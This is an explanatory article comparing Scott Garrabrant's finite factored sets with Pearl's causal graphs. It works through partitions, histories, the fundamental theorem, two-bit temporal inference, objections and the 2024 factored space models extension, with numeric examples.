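# Finite factored sets and Pearl's causal graphs: the comparison, the objections and the later extensions

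## How causal graphs and finite factored sets work

Causal inference is the study of how to work out from data what causes what. The usual obstacle is that correlation doesn't show the direction of causation. If two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Experimenters get past this obstacle by intervening. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl and others found that observation alone can sometimes reveal the direction if there are at least three variables and we examine which are independent of which. They used causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows.

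Finite factored sets serve much the same purpose as Pearl's causal graphs but are a different kind of mathematical object. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) claims that the method has two advantages over Pearl's: it doesn't need the variables to be supplied in advance, and it can handle variables that are deterministic functions of one another.

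### Pearl's inference from observation

In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says that the comparison is only with chapter two of Pearl's book *Causality*, which comes before the better-known theory of interventions. In that chapter, *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, Pearl (2013) describes an approach that he and Tom Verma pursued between 1988 and 1992. The analyst searches the data for patterns of conditional independence, interprets each pattern as a fragment of causal structure, and fits the fragments together. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one does not change the probabilities for the other.

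In a causal graph, the nodes are variables and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The arrows never form a cycle, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each variable's value is determined by its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and random noise that is independent of the noise in the other variables. It follows that, given its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that is not downstream of it. This is called the Markov condition. Equivalently, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of P(node | its parents) over all nodes.

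The rule for reading a graph's other independences is d-separation. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, explains it as a matter of connection: dependence travels along paths, and variables with no open path between them are independent. A path here is any run of edges, whichever way the arrows point. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst list the ways to block one, by the type of node in the middle:

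- In a chain A → B → C, observing B blocks the path.
- In a fork A ← B → C, observing B also blocks it.
- In a collider A → B ← C, the path starts out blocked, and observing B or anything downstream of B opens it.

The reasoning so far goes from graph to data. To infer a graph from data, Pearl's method needs a further assumption, faithfulness, which is that every independence in the data follows from the graph's structure and none is a numerical coincidence. Slides from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems combine the two assumptions into the rule that one should accept a graph only if its d-separations are exactly the independences in the data.

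A variable can be independent of one of its causes by coincidence. The teaching notes *Bayesian Networks* describe a bell that rings if two fair coins land alike. The first coin helps determine whether the bell rings, but the two are independent because the bell has a one-half chance of ringing whichever way that coin lands. If the second coin instead has a 60% chance of heads, the two become dependent, and the bell rings 60% of the time when the first coin shows heads and 40% when it shows tails. Probabilities without special values such as exactly 1/2 are said to be in general position. Garrabrant tells Filan that both frameworks assume probabilities are in general position.

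### What a collider reveals

Suppose that 10% of people have a burnt tongue, that 10% independently have COVID, and that either condition always numbs the tongue and nothing else does (the UMass slides use a similar case). Then 19% of people have numb tongues, and about 53% of them are infected. Among those known to have a burn as well, only 10% are infected, because the burn already accounts for the numbness. So burn and infection are dependent among people with numb tongues, even though they are independent in the whole population.

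Now hand an analyst the three columns of data with no story attached. Burn and infection are independent, so no arrow joins them. Each depends on numbness, whatever else one conditions on, so an edge joins each of them to numbness. That leaves four ways to point two arrows. A chain through numbness, in either direction, would make burn and infection dependent overall and independent given numbness, which is the reverse of what the data show. A fork out of numbness would do the same. Only the collider fits, so both arrows point into numbness. (An analyst who allows for unmeasured common causes concludes a little less, namely that numbness causes neither of the other two.)

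If there are only two variables, X and Y, and they are dependent, the dependence could come from X → Y, Y → X or a hidden common cause. Any joint distribution can be written as either P(x)·P(y | x) or P(y)·P(x | y), so more data of the same sort will not settle the direction. More generally, by Verma and Pearl's 1990 theorem, which the Max Planck Institute slides state, two graphs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among triples whose outer nodes are not joined by an edge. X → Y and Y → X meet both conditions because they have the same single edge and no colliders.

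### Partitions and factorizations

The analyst in that example received three columns labelled burn, infection and numbness. In MIRI's transcript of his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant objects that the phrase "given a collection of variables" hides a lot of the work, because somebody has already decided how to divide the situation into variables. His alternative starts from a bare set of possibilities and treats every way of dividing it as a variable.

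A partition of a set is a division of it into non-empty, non-overlapping parts. It acts as a question about an element whose answers are the parts. On the four-element set {00, 01, 10, 11} three partitions matter most:

- X sorts the strings by their first bit, which gives {{00, 01}, {10, 11}}.
- Y sorts them by their second bit, which gives {{00, 10}, {01, 11}}.
- V sorts them by the question "do the bits differ?", which gives {{00, 11}, {01, 10}}.

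This set has fifteen partitions. None is privileged, so V is as much a variable as X or Y, although someone who thinks of the elements as pairs of bits will tend to see V as secondary.

A factorization of a set S is a set of partitions of S, called factors, such that any choice of one part from each factor gives parts with exactly one element in common. Every factor must be non-trivial, meaning it has more than one part (the empty set is a degenerate exception). A factorization presents S as a product, whereas a partition presents it as a sum of pieces, so the number of elements in S is the product of the numbers of parts in the factors. A finite factored set is a finite set S together with a factorization B of S.

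The four-element set has four factorizations, because the numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4. This allows either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. The one-factor version is {W}, where W separates all four strings, and the two-factor versions are {X, Y}, {X, V} and {Y, V}. X, Y and V cannot all be factors together, because no string has first bit 0, second bit 0 and bits that differ. A set with a prime number of elements has only the one-factor version, while Garrabrant counts 61 factorizations for six elements and 1,681 for eight. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which added it as A338681 in April 2021.

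### History, orthogonality and "before"

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it, in the sense that every other set that determines the variable contains the history. Such a set exists because, if two sets of factors each determine a variable, the factors they have in common determine it too.

Take the factorization {X, V}. The first bit is itself a factor, so its history is {X}. Likewise the history of "do the bits differ?" is {V}. The second bit is not a factor, and to find it one must know the first bit and whether the second differs from it, so its history is {X, V}. The other factorizations give other answers:

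| Factorization | History of first bit | History of second bit | History of "do the bits differ?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W} | {W} | {W} | {W} |
| {X, Y} | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} |
| {X, V} | {X} | {X, V} | {V} |
| {Y, V} | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} |

Two variables are orthogonal when their histories share no factor. One variable is before another when its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before when the containment is proper. Under {X, V}, the first bit is strictly before the second and orthogonal to V. Under {X, Y}, the two bits are orthogonal, and both are strictly before V. The right factorization has to be inferred from the data, which is sometimes possible with two bits.

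In the talk, Garrabrant motivates the name "before" for the subset relation by comparing histories to past light cones in physics, where an earlier event's cone lies inside a later one's. The example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. The factors are the cells' starting states. A cell's state after one step has a history of nine factors, the starting states of that cell and the eight around it. After two steps the history is a five-by-five block that contains those nine, so the earlier state is strictly before the later one. Garrabrant also proves that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X, a condition that doesn't mention histories.

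Garrabrant describes factors to Filan as, roughly, independent sources of randomness, so they are different from the nodes of a graph. For a graph X → Y, the factored set would have one factor that determines X and a second for the additional randomness in Y. The history of Y then contains both factors, while the history of X contains only the first, so X is strictly before Y, as the arrow suggests.

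### Conditioning

Orthogonality corresponds to plain independence. The collider example turned on conditional independence, and here the definition gets harder. Let E be a subset of S, the event that someone has learned to be true. The conditional history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

1. If two elements of E agree on every factor in H, they lie in the same part of X.
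2. Take any two elements s and t of E, and build a new element with the values of s on the factors in H and the values of t on all the other factors. The new element is also in E.

The first condition restricts the old definition to E, so H only has to determine X once E is known. The second, which does not involve X, requires H to contain all or none of any group of factors that learning E makes dependent on one another.

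A two-coin example shows why the definition needs the second condition. Let the factors be the first coin X and the second coin Y, and suppose someone learns that the coins match, so E = {00, 11}. Under the first condition alone, either {X} or {Y} would be enough to determine X. These sets are disjoint, so there would be no smallest set and therefore no well-defined history. The natural-looking choice of {X} for the first coin and {Y} for the second would be worse. Those histories are disjoint, so the coins would count as orthogonal given E, even though each coin then determines the other.

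The second condition rules out both {X} and {Y}. If H = {X}, taking the first coin from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, which is outside E. If H = {Y}, taking the second coin from 00 and the first from 11 gives 10, which is also outside E. Only H = {X, Y} satisfies both conditions, so it is the conditional history of each coin. The histories overlap, so the coins are not orthogonal given that they match.

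Two variables are orthogonal given a third when their conditional histories are disjoint for every value of the third. The calculation gives the same result if the coins differ, so X and Y are not orthogonal given V, although they are orthogonal without conditioning. V plays the same role here as numbness did in the collider example.

### The fundamental theorem

Nothing so far involves probability. To bring it in, consider the distributions on S that make the factors independent, so that the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of the parts containing it, one part from each factor. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every such distribution. In symbols, for all parts x, y and z,

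P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

Garrabrant's proof replaces probabilities with polynomials. Each part of each factor becomes an unknown, each element becomes the product of the unknowns for its parts, and each subset of S becomes the sum of its elements' products. If the equation above holds for every permitted distribution, it must also hold for the polynomials. Because polynomials factor uniquely into irreducible pieces, no factor can then belong to the conditional histories of both X and Y. In the coin example, the polynomial for the whole set is x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁, which factors into (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁), with one piece for each coin. The polynomial for "the coins match", x₀y₀ + x₁y₁, is irreducible.

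The theorem covers all distributions on the factored set, but an analyst has only one. To infer orthogonality from an independence observed in that distribution, the analyst must therefore assume that it is in general position, just as Pearl's method requires faithfulness. Both methods would give wrong results in the example of the bell and two fair coins, where these assumptions fail.

Orthogonality, unlike independence in a single distribution, always satisfies a rule called composition: if X is orthogonal to Y and to W, then X is orthogonal to Y and W taken together. Independence can violate this rule. The same bell is independent of each fair coin, but the two coins together determine it completely. Conditional orthogonality satisfies composition and four other rules, which makes it a compositional semigraphoid in the terminology of graphical models. d-separation satisfies one more rule,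 but Garrabrant argues in the MIRI talk that nobody should have wanted it, because it works poorly with deterministic variables.

Garrabrant's slides *Finite Factored Sets* compare the two frameworks in a table. Each row pairs notions that serve the same purpose but rest on quite different mathematics.

| Pearl | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|
| A given collection of variables | All partitions of a given set |
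| Causal graph (DAG) | Finite factored set |
| Directed path between nodes | "Before" |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality |
| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |
| Compositional graphoid | Compositional semigraphoid |
| d-separation corresponds to conditional independence | Fundamental theorem |
| Causal inference | Temporal inference |

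## Inferring order from two binary variables

Pearl's method does not check the list of variables that the analyst is given. Garrabrant gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Factored sets do not need this list, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as distinct. The method therefore makes some assumptions about how to divide up the situation, but fewer than Pearl's.

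The best evidence that this matters is a case with only two dependent bits, X and Y, which Pearl's method cannot put in order. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant argues that people given X and Y as the variables overlook the obvious further question of whether X is independent of X XOR Y. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, so X XOR Y is the partition V from the four-string example. If X is independent of V, and V is not constant, then X is strictly before Y.

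### The two-bit proof

Garrabrant looks for a model of Ω, the set of outcomes. A model consists of a factored set on another finite set S and a function f from S to Ω. Several elements of S may map to the same outcome, because two situations may differ in ways that the data don't record.Searching only for factorizations of Ω itself would be too restrictive, since it would leave out these differences. Any partition of Ω gives a partition of S in which two elements share a part if f sends them to outcomes that share a part. Every variable on Ω therefore has a history in every model.

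An orthogonality database records the evidence in two lists, one of the orthogonalities (conditional or not) that a model must have and one of those it must lack. X is before Y according to the database only if X is strictly before Y in every model that fits both lists. If one model fits, infinitely many do, since one can always add a factor that f does not depend on. Showing that X is before Y therefore requires a proof, because the models cannot all be checked one at a time.

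For two bits, the database needs two entries: X is orthogonal to V, and V is not orthogonal to itself. The second entry means that V is not constant, because only a constant has an empty history. Let H(X), H(Y) and H(V) be the histories of X, Y and V in any model that fits the database.

1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in H(V). All of H(X) therefore lies inside H(Y).
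3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out V, so every factor in H(V) is in H(X) or H(Y). None is in H(X), so all of H(V) lies inside H(Y) too.
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) and not in H(X), which makes X strictly before Y.

At least one model does fit, namely the factorization {X, V} of the four strings.

For a case with numbers, suppose that someone sends a bit X down a noisy line, and that interference flips 20% of bits, whether they are 0s or 1s. Y is the bit that arrives, and V records whether a flip happened. If 30% of the bits sent are 1s, the probabilities are:

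| Sent (X) | Received (Y) | Flipped (V) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

X is independent of V, since a flip has probability 0.2 whether X is 0 (0.14/0.70) or 1 (0.06/0.30). Y does depend on V, since about 37% of received 1s are flipped bits (0.14/0.38), compared with about 10% of received 0s (0.06/0.62). The shares differ because the sender transmits fewer 1s than 0s. An analyst who has only the four probabilities and assumes general position can conclude that the sent bit comes before the received one.

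### Blue, grue and a third bit

Garrabrant thinks the same proof can distinguish natural concepts from contrived ones. His example adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Call it grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" could define blue as "a grue 1 or a bleen 0", so logic alone doesn't make colour the more basic idea. But if X is the number and V is the colour, then Y is the grue/bleen distinction, and the proof places both number and colour before Y.

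This result depends on the data, since colour would be the derived concept if number and grueness were the independent pair. Garrabrant therefore claims only that being primitive in this sense is part of what makes a concept good to think with.

In a longer example with a third bit, Z, the analyst can derive that X is before Y and Y is before Z. The analyst knows that X is orthogonal to V, that Z is orthogonal to both X and V given Y but to neither without it, and that Y does not completely determine Z. Garrabrant's model has a factor for X, a factor for V and a three-valued factor that sets Z to 0, sets Z to 1 or copies Y to Z. The model has twelve elements and Ω has only eight, so the function f is needed to map the model to Ω.

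Garrabrant worked out both proofs by hand and left open whether the general problem is decidable, meaning that an algorithm could always determine in finite time whether a given order follows from a given database. A search through larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample if the order does not follow, but it will never end if the order does follow, unless someone proves a limit on how large a model one has to check. One could search for proofs like those above at the same time, but Garrabrant didn't know whether that could be made efficient, and suggested to Filan that other people work on the computational side. In a comment on the post *using finite factored sets for causal representation*, someone working on the framework said they were writing up a decidability result and planned to work on efficiency next. No proof of either seems to have been published by December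 2026.

### How much other methods can infer

Pearl's method cannot order X and Y from those two columns alone, but it can if the analyst adds V as a third column. X and V are independent, and each depends on Y whatever else one conditions on, as with the burnt tongues and infections, so the ordinary rules give the collider X → Y ← V. In this example, Pearl's analyst lacks only a reason to add the column.

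Adding columns doesn't work in general. In the three-bit example, X and V together determine Y, so Y and Z are independent given X and V. Z is also independent of X given Y, and of V given Y. Pearl's rules would therefore leave Z with no edges, even though Z depends on X and on V. No causal graph on these four columns has exactly the observed independences, so faithfulness fails, but the factored-set proof still holds.

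Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009) had already found a way to order two bits with causal graphs, by using more than conditional independence. In *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, they consider pairs in which Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. For variables with m possible values, the addition can be modulo m, which is XOR for bits. They infer that X causes Y if the data fit such a model from X to Y but not from Y to X. To check the fit in each direction, they estimate f, calculate the leftover noise and test whether it is independent of the supposed cause. With Y = X XOR N, the leftover noise is V, so their test for two bits is the same as Garrabrant's.

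The match is exact in the notation of Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, who turn each causal hypothesis into an equation about the observed probabilities. Write p₀₁ for the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1, and so on. The data fit Y = X XOR noise if

p₀₀ · p₁₀ = p₀₁ · p₁₁,

and they fit X = Y XOR noise if

p₀₀ · p₀₁ = p₁₀ · p₁₁.

On the noisy line, both sides of the first equation are 0.0336. The sides of the other are 0.0784 and 0.0144, so it fails. The first equation holds exactly when X is independent of V.

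So users of causal graphs could already make this inference by 2009, and Garrabrant's contribution is a different justification for it. Peters and colleagues assume additive noise and use Occam's razor to prefer the direction that fits. Garrabrant's proof covers every finite model, whatever the mechanism, but it needs general position. Both tests are narrow, because if the line corrupted 1s more often than 0s, the sent bit would still come first, but X would depend on V and neither test would give an order. In addition, a finite sample can show only a good fit, not exact equality.

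Garrabrant also suggests inferring time from the shape of the distribution when there are no independences to use. A model with two binary factors has two adjustable probabilities, whereas a distribution over four outcomes has three, so the distributions the model allows form a surface in a three-dimensional space. Lee and Spekkens derive equations that describe surfaces of this kind, but they doubt that their algebra will scale to many variables, because the worst cases need exponentially growing memory.

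Lee and Spekkens also prove that hidden common causes, with no arrow between the two bits, could produce any distribution that a direct influence between them produces. On the noisy line, for instance, a hidden bit might set X and also, after some noise, set Y. No statistics on X and Y will distinguish this from X → Y. Garrabrant's conclusion that X is before Y still holds, because it requires only that the history of X (the hidden bit) be properly contained in the history of Y (the hidden bit and the noise), not that X cause Y.

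Garrabrant concedes in the MIRI talk that Pearl's method can infer some orders that factored sets cannot, and attributes this to the extra assumptions that come with accepting a list of variables.

### When the bits are fair

If all four probabilities are positive, both equations above hold exactly when p₀₀ = p₁₁ and p₀₁ = p₁₀, that is, when X and Y each have probability 1/2 of being 1. For example, if p₀₀ = p₁₁ = 0.4 and p₀₁ = p₁₀ = 0.1, the bits differ 20% of the time whatever the value of X or of Y. By the two-bit proof, X would then be strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, which is impossible.

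No model fits these data. V would have to be orthogonal to X and to Y, and therefore, by composition, to the two together. But X and Y together determine V, so V would have to be constant. An analyst who records every independence will notice the contradiction, much as the procedure of Peters and colleagues returns "I do not know" when both directions fit. Checking only X against V will give a definite but unsupported answer.

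This is easy to do by accident. Suppose a survey records whether each household's income is above the median and whether its rent is. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, so each variable passes the test against the other, however income and rent are related. Garrabrant raises the related case in which all four outcomes are equally likely. He calls it a major obstacle to one hoped-for application, inferring the order among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner assigns to them. In that application, the four outcomes will probably often be equally likely, at least approximately.

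In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant replies by assuming general position, which Pearl's framework also needs. If the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, accidental independences would almost never occur. This is a fair answer to the claim that factored sets do worse than causal graphs here, but it is a weaker defence of the inference itself, because probabilities often take special values for a reason. Garrabrant accepts that a reasoner with no grounds for preferring one of two options may well give each a probability of 1/2. Filan adds that a computer can output only countably many probabilities, so the assumption may exclude all of them.

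Garrabrant's idea for a repair is to pair a factored set with a group of symmetries, which are swaps that must leave the probabilities unchanged. For strings of five bits, allowing any two positions to be swapped would leave only the distributions in which the bits are independent and identically distributed. In the two-bit case, one could use the factorization {X, V} and require that swapping the values of X change nothing. X would then have to be fair, and the probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 would fit. But they would fit {Y, V} equally well with the same requirement on Y, so symmetries would remove the contradiction without showing which bit came first. They would also break the fundamental theorem as it stands, because under {X, V} the variables Y and V would be independent in every permitted distribution even though their histories overlap.

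### Whether "before" means earlier

One can also accept the proof but object to calling the relation "before". Suppose ten sealed envelopes each contain a number, and let the ten numbers be the factors. If Alice ends up knowing three of the numbers and Bob ends up knowing all ten, then Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, even if Bob opened all the envelopes first and then told Alice three of the numbers. On this view, "before" means only that one thing depends on fewer basic facts than another.

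A good reply is that real people misread and mishear. If each act of reading or telling can go wrong independently, each adds a factor of its own, and the histories change:

| What happens | Without errors | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reads three envelopes and Bob separately reads all ten | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's | Neither is before the other |
| Alice reads three and tells Bob, who reads the other seven | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's |
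| Bob reads all ten and tells Alice about three | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's | Neither is before the other |

When copying introduces errors, Alice's knowledge comes before Bob's only when Bob got some of his from Alice. When Bob tells Alice about three envelopes, Bob's knowledge of those three comes before Alice's knowledge, as it should. The objection therefore applies only to perfect copying.

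But perfect copying can't be dismissed as an oddity in a theory that is supposed to handle deterministic variables. The Game of Life, for example, has no noise. A cell's state after one step has nine starting cells in its history. The starting state of the five-by-five block around that cell has twenty-five starting cells in its history, including all nine. The cell's state at step one is therefore strictly before the block's state at step zero in the theory's order, even though it comes later in time.

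Garrabrant embraces results like this one. The cell's later state is a function of the starting block, so it is a coarser description of that block, and Garrabrant tells Filan that a coarser description of something is never later than a finer one. This reflects the view that nothing about a variable is real beyond its information content, which Garrabrant regards as the biggest philosophical difference from Pearl. On this view, if X′ is a perfect copy of X, the two are the same partition, and it makes no sense to ask which one Y responds to. Likewise, if Alice never errs, Alice's knowledge is the same variable as the contents of three envelopes.

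In a causal graph, X and X′ can be separate nodes, and it matters which one has the arrow to Y. Consider a lamp that always shows whether a switch is on, and a motor that starts when the switch is on. An engineer could have wired the motor to the switch or to a light sensor facing the lamp. Pearl would draw a different graph for each wiring, and covering the lamp would show which graph was right. For Garrabrant, the lamp and the switch are one variable as long as they agree in every outcome in the set. To represent the difference in wiring, an analyst has to add outcomes in which the lamp is covered.

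## Deterministic relationships and levels of abstraction

The lamp and the switch determine each other, but most deterministic relationships run one way. For example, the kinetic energies of the particles in a gas determine its temperature, but many different combinations of energies give the same temperature. Reasoning about both levels at once requires variables that are functions of other variables. Garrabrant's second claim is that factored sets can handle such variables and causal graphs can't. Garrabrant made this claim only briefly in 2021, and limited it to inference without data from interventions. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim with a counterexample and restates the theory in the ordinary language of probability.

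In the new version, a factored space is a sample space that is a Cartesian product with one axis for each factor, and variables are functions on this space instead of partitions of it. A factored space model adds a function from this space to the possible observations, which plays the same role as f in the two-bit proof. Histories and "before" keep their meanings, and orthogonality is now called "structural independence".

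### Two bits and their sum

The counterexample in the paper uses the mean of a list of numbers, but two bits are enough. Let A and B be independent bits that are 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.6. Let M be their sum, and let W = M + N, where N is another independent bit that is 1 with probability 0.2. Then:

- The bits are independent of W given M. If M is 1, then W is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, whether the bits are 01 or 10. If M is 0 or 2, the bits are already known.
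- M is independent of W given the bits. Someone who knows both bits knows M, so W has nothing to add.
- W depends on the bits and on M. The probability that W = 0 is 0.224 overall, but 0.8 if both bits are 0 and zero if either is 1.

No causal graph has exactly these independences, because d-separation always satisfies the intersection axiom. Under that axiom, if W is d-separated from the bits given M, and from M given the bits, then W is d-separated from M and the bits together with nothing given.

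To see why, suppose that a graph has an open path from W to M or to one of the bits when nothing has been observed. Such a path has no colliders. Starting from W, the path reaches either M or a bit first. If it reaches M first, the path up to M contains no bits, so observing the bits doesn't block it, and M and W stay connected given the bits. If it reaches a bit first, the path up to that bit doesn't contain M, so observing M doesn't block it. Either way, one of the first two independences is missing from the graph. Adding hidden variables doesn't help, because the argument works whatever other nodes are on the path.

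The obvious graph, with arrows from A and B to M and from M to W, gets the causes right. It misses only the second independence, because d-separation never separates two nodes joined by an edge. Inferring a graph from the independences leads to worse errors. An analyst who removes an edge whenever some conditional independence permits it will remove every edge at W, just as Z lost its edges in the three-bit example.

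The factored space has three factors, A, B and N, and eight elements. Its histories are:

| What is known | History of the two bits | History of M | History of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B, N} |
| Both bits | empty | empty | {N} |
| M = 0 or M = 2 | empty | empty | {N} |
| M = 1 | {A, B} | empty | {N} |

In the last row, the bits must be 01 or 10. Changing only one bit would change the sum, so the bits' history includes both factors, while N can still vary freely. W's history shares no factor with the bits' history in either row where M is known, or with M's history when both bits are known. When nothing is known, W's history overlaps with both. The factored space therefore represents all three facts correctly.

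### Where the rules differ

Garrabrant and colleagues compare ordinary independence, d-separation and structural independence on six rules. In the table, X ⊥ Y | Z means that X is independent of (or separated from) Y given Z. Each rule also has a version with one more variable added to every condition.

| Rule | If | Then | Independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
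| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y | Y ⊥ X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ (Y, Z) | X ⊥ Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union | X ⊥ (Y, Z) | X ⊥ Z given Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z given Y | X ⊥ (Y, Z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ Z given Y | X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | Yes | No |
| Composition | X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z | X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | Yes | Yes |

Garrabrant thinks nobody should have wanted the extra rule, intersection. Independence satisfies it when every combination of values has a positive probability, but a deterministic function always rules out some combinations. For example, two 0s can't have a sum of 2.

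Structural independence, like d-separation, satisfies composition, which means that a variable independent of each of two others is also independent of the pair. Probabilistic independence does not always satisfy it. For example, if a bell rings when two fair coins match, the bell is independent of each coin but not of the pair. No factored space or graph can therefore match all the independences in this example.

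Researchers who use graphs also take XOR, the same relationship with the bell's two values swapped, as their standard example of a failure of faithfulness. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) keeps the graph and weakens the assumption, looking at how a variable depends on several others jointly. It concedes that such relationships may be uncommon in nature.

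### An older repair for graphs

Users of graphs have long known that many distributions have no perfect map, a graph whose d-separations match the distribution's independences exactly. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, report that no scheme with reasonable (polynomial) storage could represent every pattern of independence. They settle for graphs that imply no false independences and as many true ones as possible.

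They also describe D-separation, with a capital D, an extension for deterministic variables. The analyst marks the nodes that are functions of their parents, and a path counts as blocked if the observed variables determine any node on it. Garrabrant and colleagues state that D-separation doesn't cover their counterexample, but under the 1988 definition it does. The two bits determine M, which lies at one end of the path M → W, so observing the bits blocks that path. D-separation also gives the correct result for the other two facts.

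D-separation does miss an independence in a slightly larger example, which adds a bit C that is a noisy copy of B. Since M is the sum of A and B, M and A determine B, so B and C are independent given M and A. But B has no parents, so nothing in the marked graph shows that M and A determine it, and the path B → C stays open. D-separation has to leave the path open because the graph records only that M is some function of A and B. If M were A OR B, B would still be uncertain when A = 1. A factored space model includes the function, so the history of B given M and A is empty.

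Geiger and Pearl report that D-separation finds every independence that follows from the graph and its markings. D-separation is limited because the graph and markings don't specify the particular function. To ask about a new function of the variables, such as A XOR B, one must also first add a node for it.

### From a graph to a factored space

Any causal graph can be turned into a factored space. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a graph in which Rain causes Wet Sidewalk. The two variables are dependent, so they can't both be factors. The factors are instead the answers to three questions: did it rain, would the sidewalk get wet if it rained, and would it get wet if it didn't? This gives eight elements. Suppose the probabilities of "yes" are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order of the questions, the elements map to observations as follows:

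| Observation | Elements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet sidewalk | 111, 110 | 0.054 + 0.216 = 0.27 |
| Rain, dry sidewalk | 101, 100 | 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.03 |
| No rain, wet sidewalk | 011, 001 | 0.126 + 0.014 = 0.14 |
| No rain, dry sidewalk | 010, 000 | 0.504 + 0.056 = 0.56 |

The history of Rain contains only the first factor, while the history of Wet Sidewalk contains all three, so Rain is strictly before Wet Sidewalk. The model treats the second and third answers as independent. We can't test this by observation, since nobody sees the same sidewalk on the same day both with and without rain.

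Garrabrant and colleagues give a general method for building a factored space from a graph, with one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. They prove that two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third in the graph exactly when they are structurally independent given it in the factored space. One node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the factored space. So whenever a graph is a perfect map of a distribution, some factored space model is too.

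The translation can produce a very large factored set. A node with ten binary parents needs 1,024 factors, and each factor doubles the number of elements. In *d-Separation*, Geiger, Verma and Pearl give an algorithm that finds every node d-separated from a given set of nodes in time proportional to the number of edges. The graph is therefore easier to use for questions about the nodes alone.

The reverse translation can fail. The proof in the 2024 paper uses a single factor with values 0, 1 and 2, and two variables, the value itself and whether it is above 0. The first determines the second, so the second is independent of itself given the first, but conditioning on one node of a graph never d-separates a different node from itself. This failure is rather technical, because d-separation is usually defined only for disjoint sets of nodes. The two bits and their sum are a better example, since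 both independences there are between distinct variables.

### The theorem and its new proof

The main theorem of the 2024 paper restates the fundamental theorem with structural independence in place of orthogonality. Geiger and colleagues state the counterpart for graphs, which is that d-separation identifies exactly the independences that hold in every distribution that fits the graph. The new theorem extends this result from nodes to arbitrary functions of nodes.

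Garrabrant's original proof factored polynomials into irreducible pieces. Matthias Mayer's new proof changes one factor at a time. Call a factor relevant to an event A given C if changing the probabilities of that factor alone can change P(A | C). Now suppose that A and B are independent given C in every permitted distribution, and take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ only in one factor. Their average also makes the factors independent, so A and B must be independent given C in P, in Q and in the average. Writing out the three equations and cancelling terms leaves

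(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0.

So the change from P to Q cannot affect the probabilities of both A and B. A further step extends this to all such pairs of distributions, so no factor is relevant to both events. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the history of an event contains only relevant factors. This implies that the two histories are disjoint.

Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthen the theorem. If X and Y are independent given Z throughout some non-empty open set of permitted distributions, however small, they are structurally independent given Z. This is because the independence equation is a polynomial in the factors' probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout an open region is zero everywhere. So if X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, an arbitrarily small change to the factors' probabilities can make them dependent given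 Z.

This supports the assumption of general position, but an analyst with only one distribution still has to make that assumption. An independence that persisted across several populations with slightly different probabilities would be better evidence.

### A rival to Pearl or a generalization

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reads factored sets as independent noise variables and arbitrary deterministic functions of them. On this reading, factored sets generalize Pearl's models, which are the special case in which each node has its own noise and depends on everything else only through its parents.

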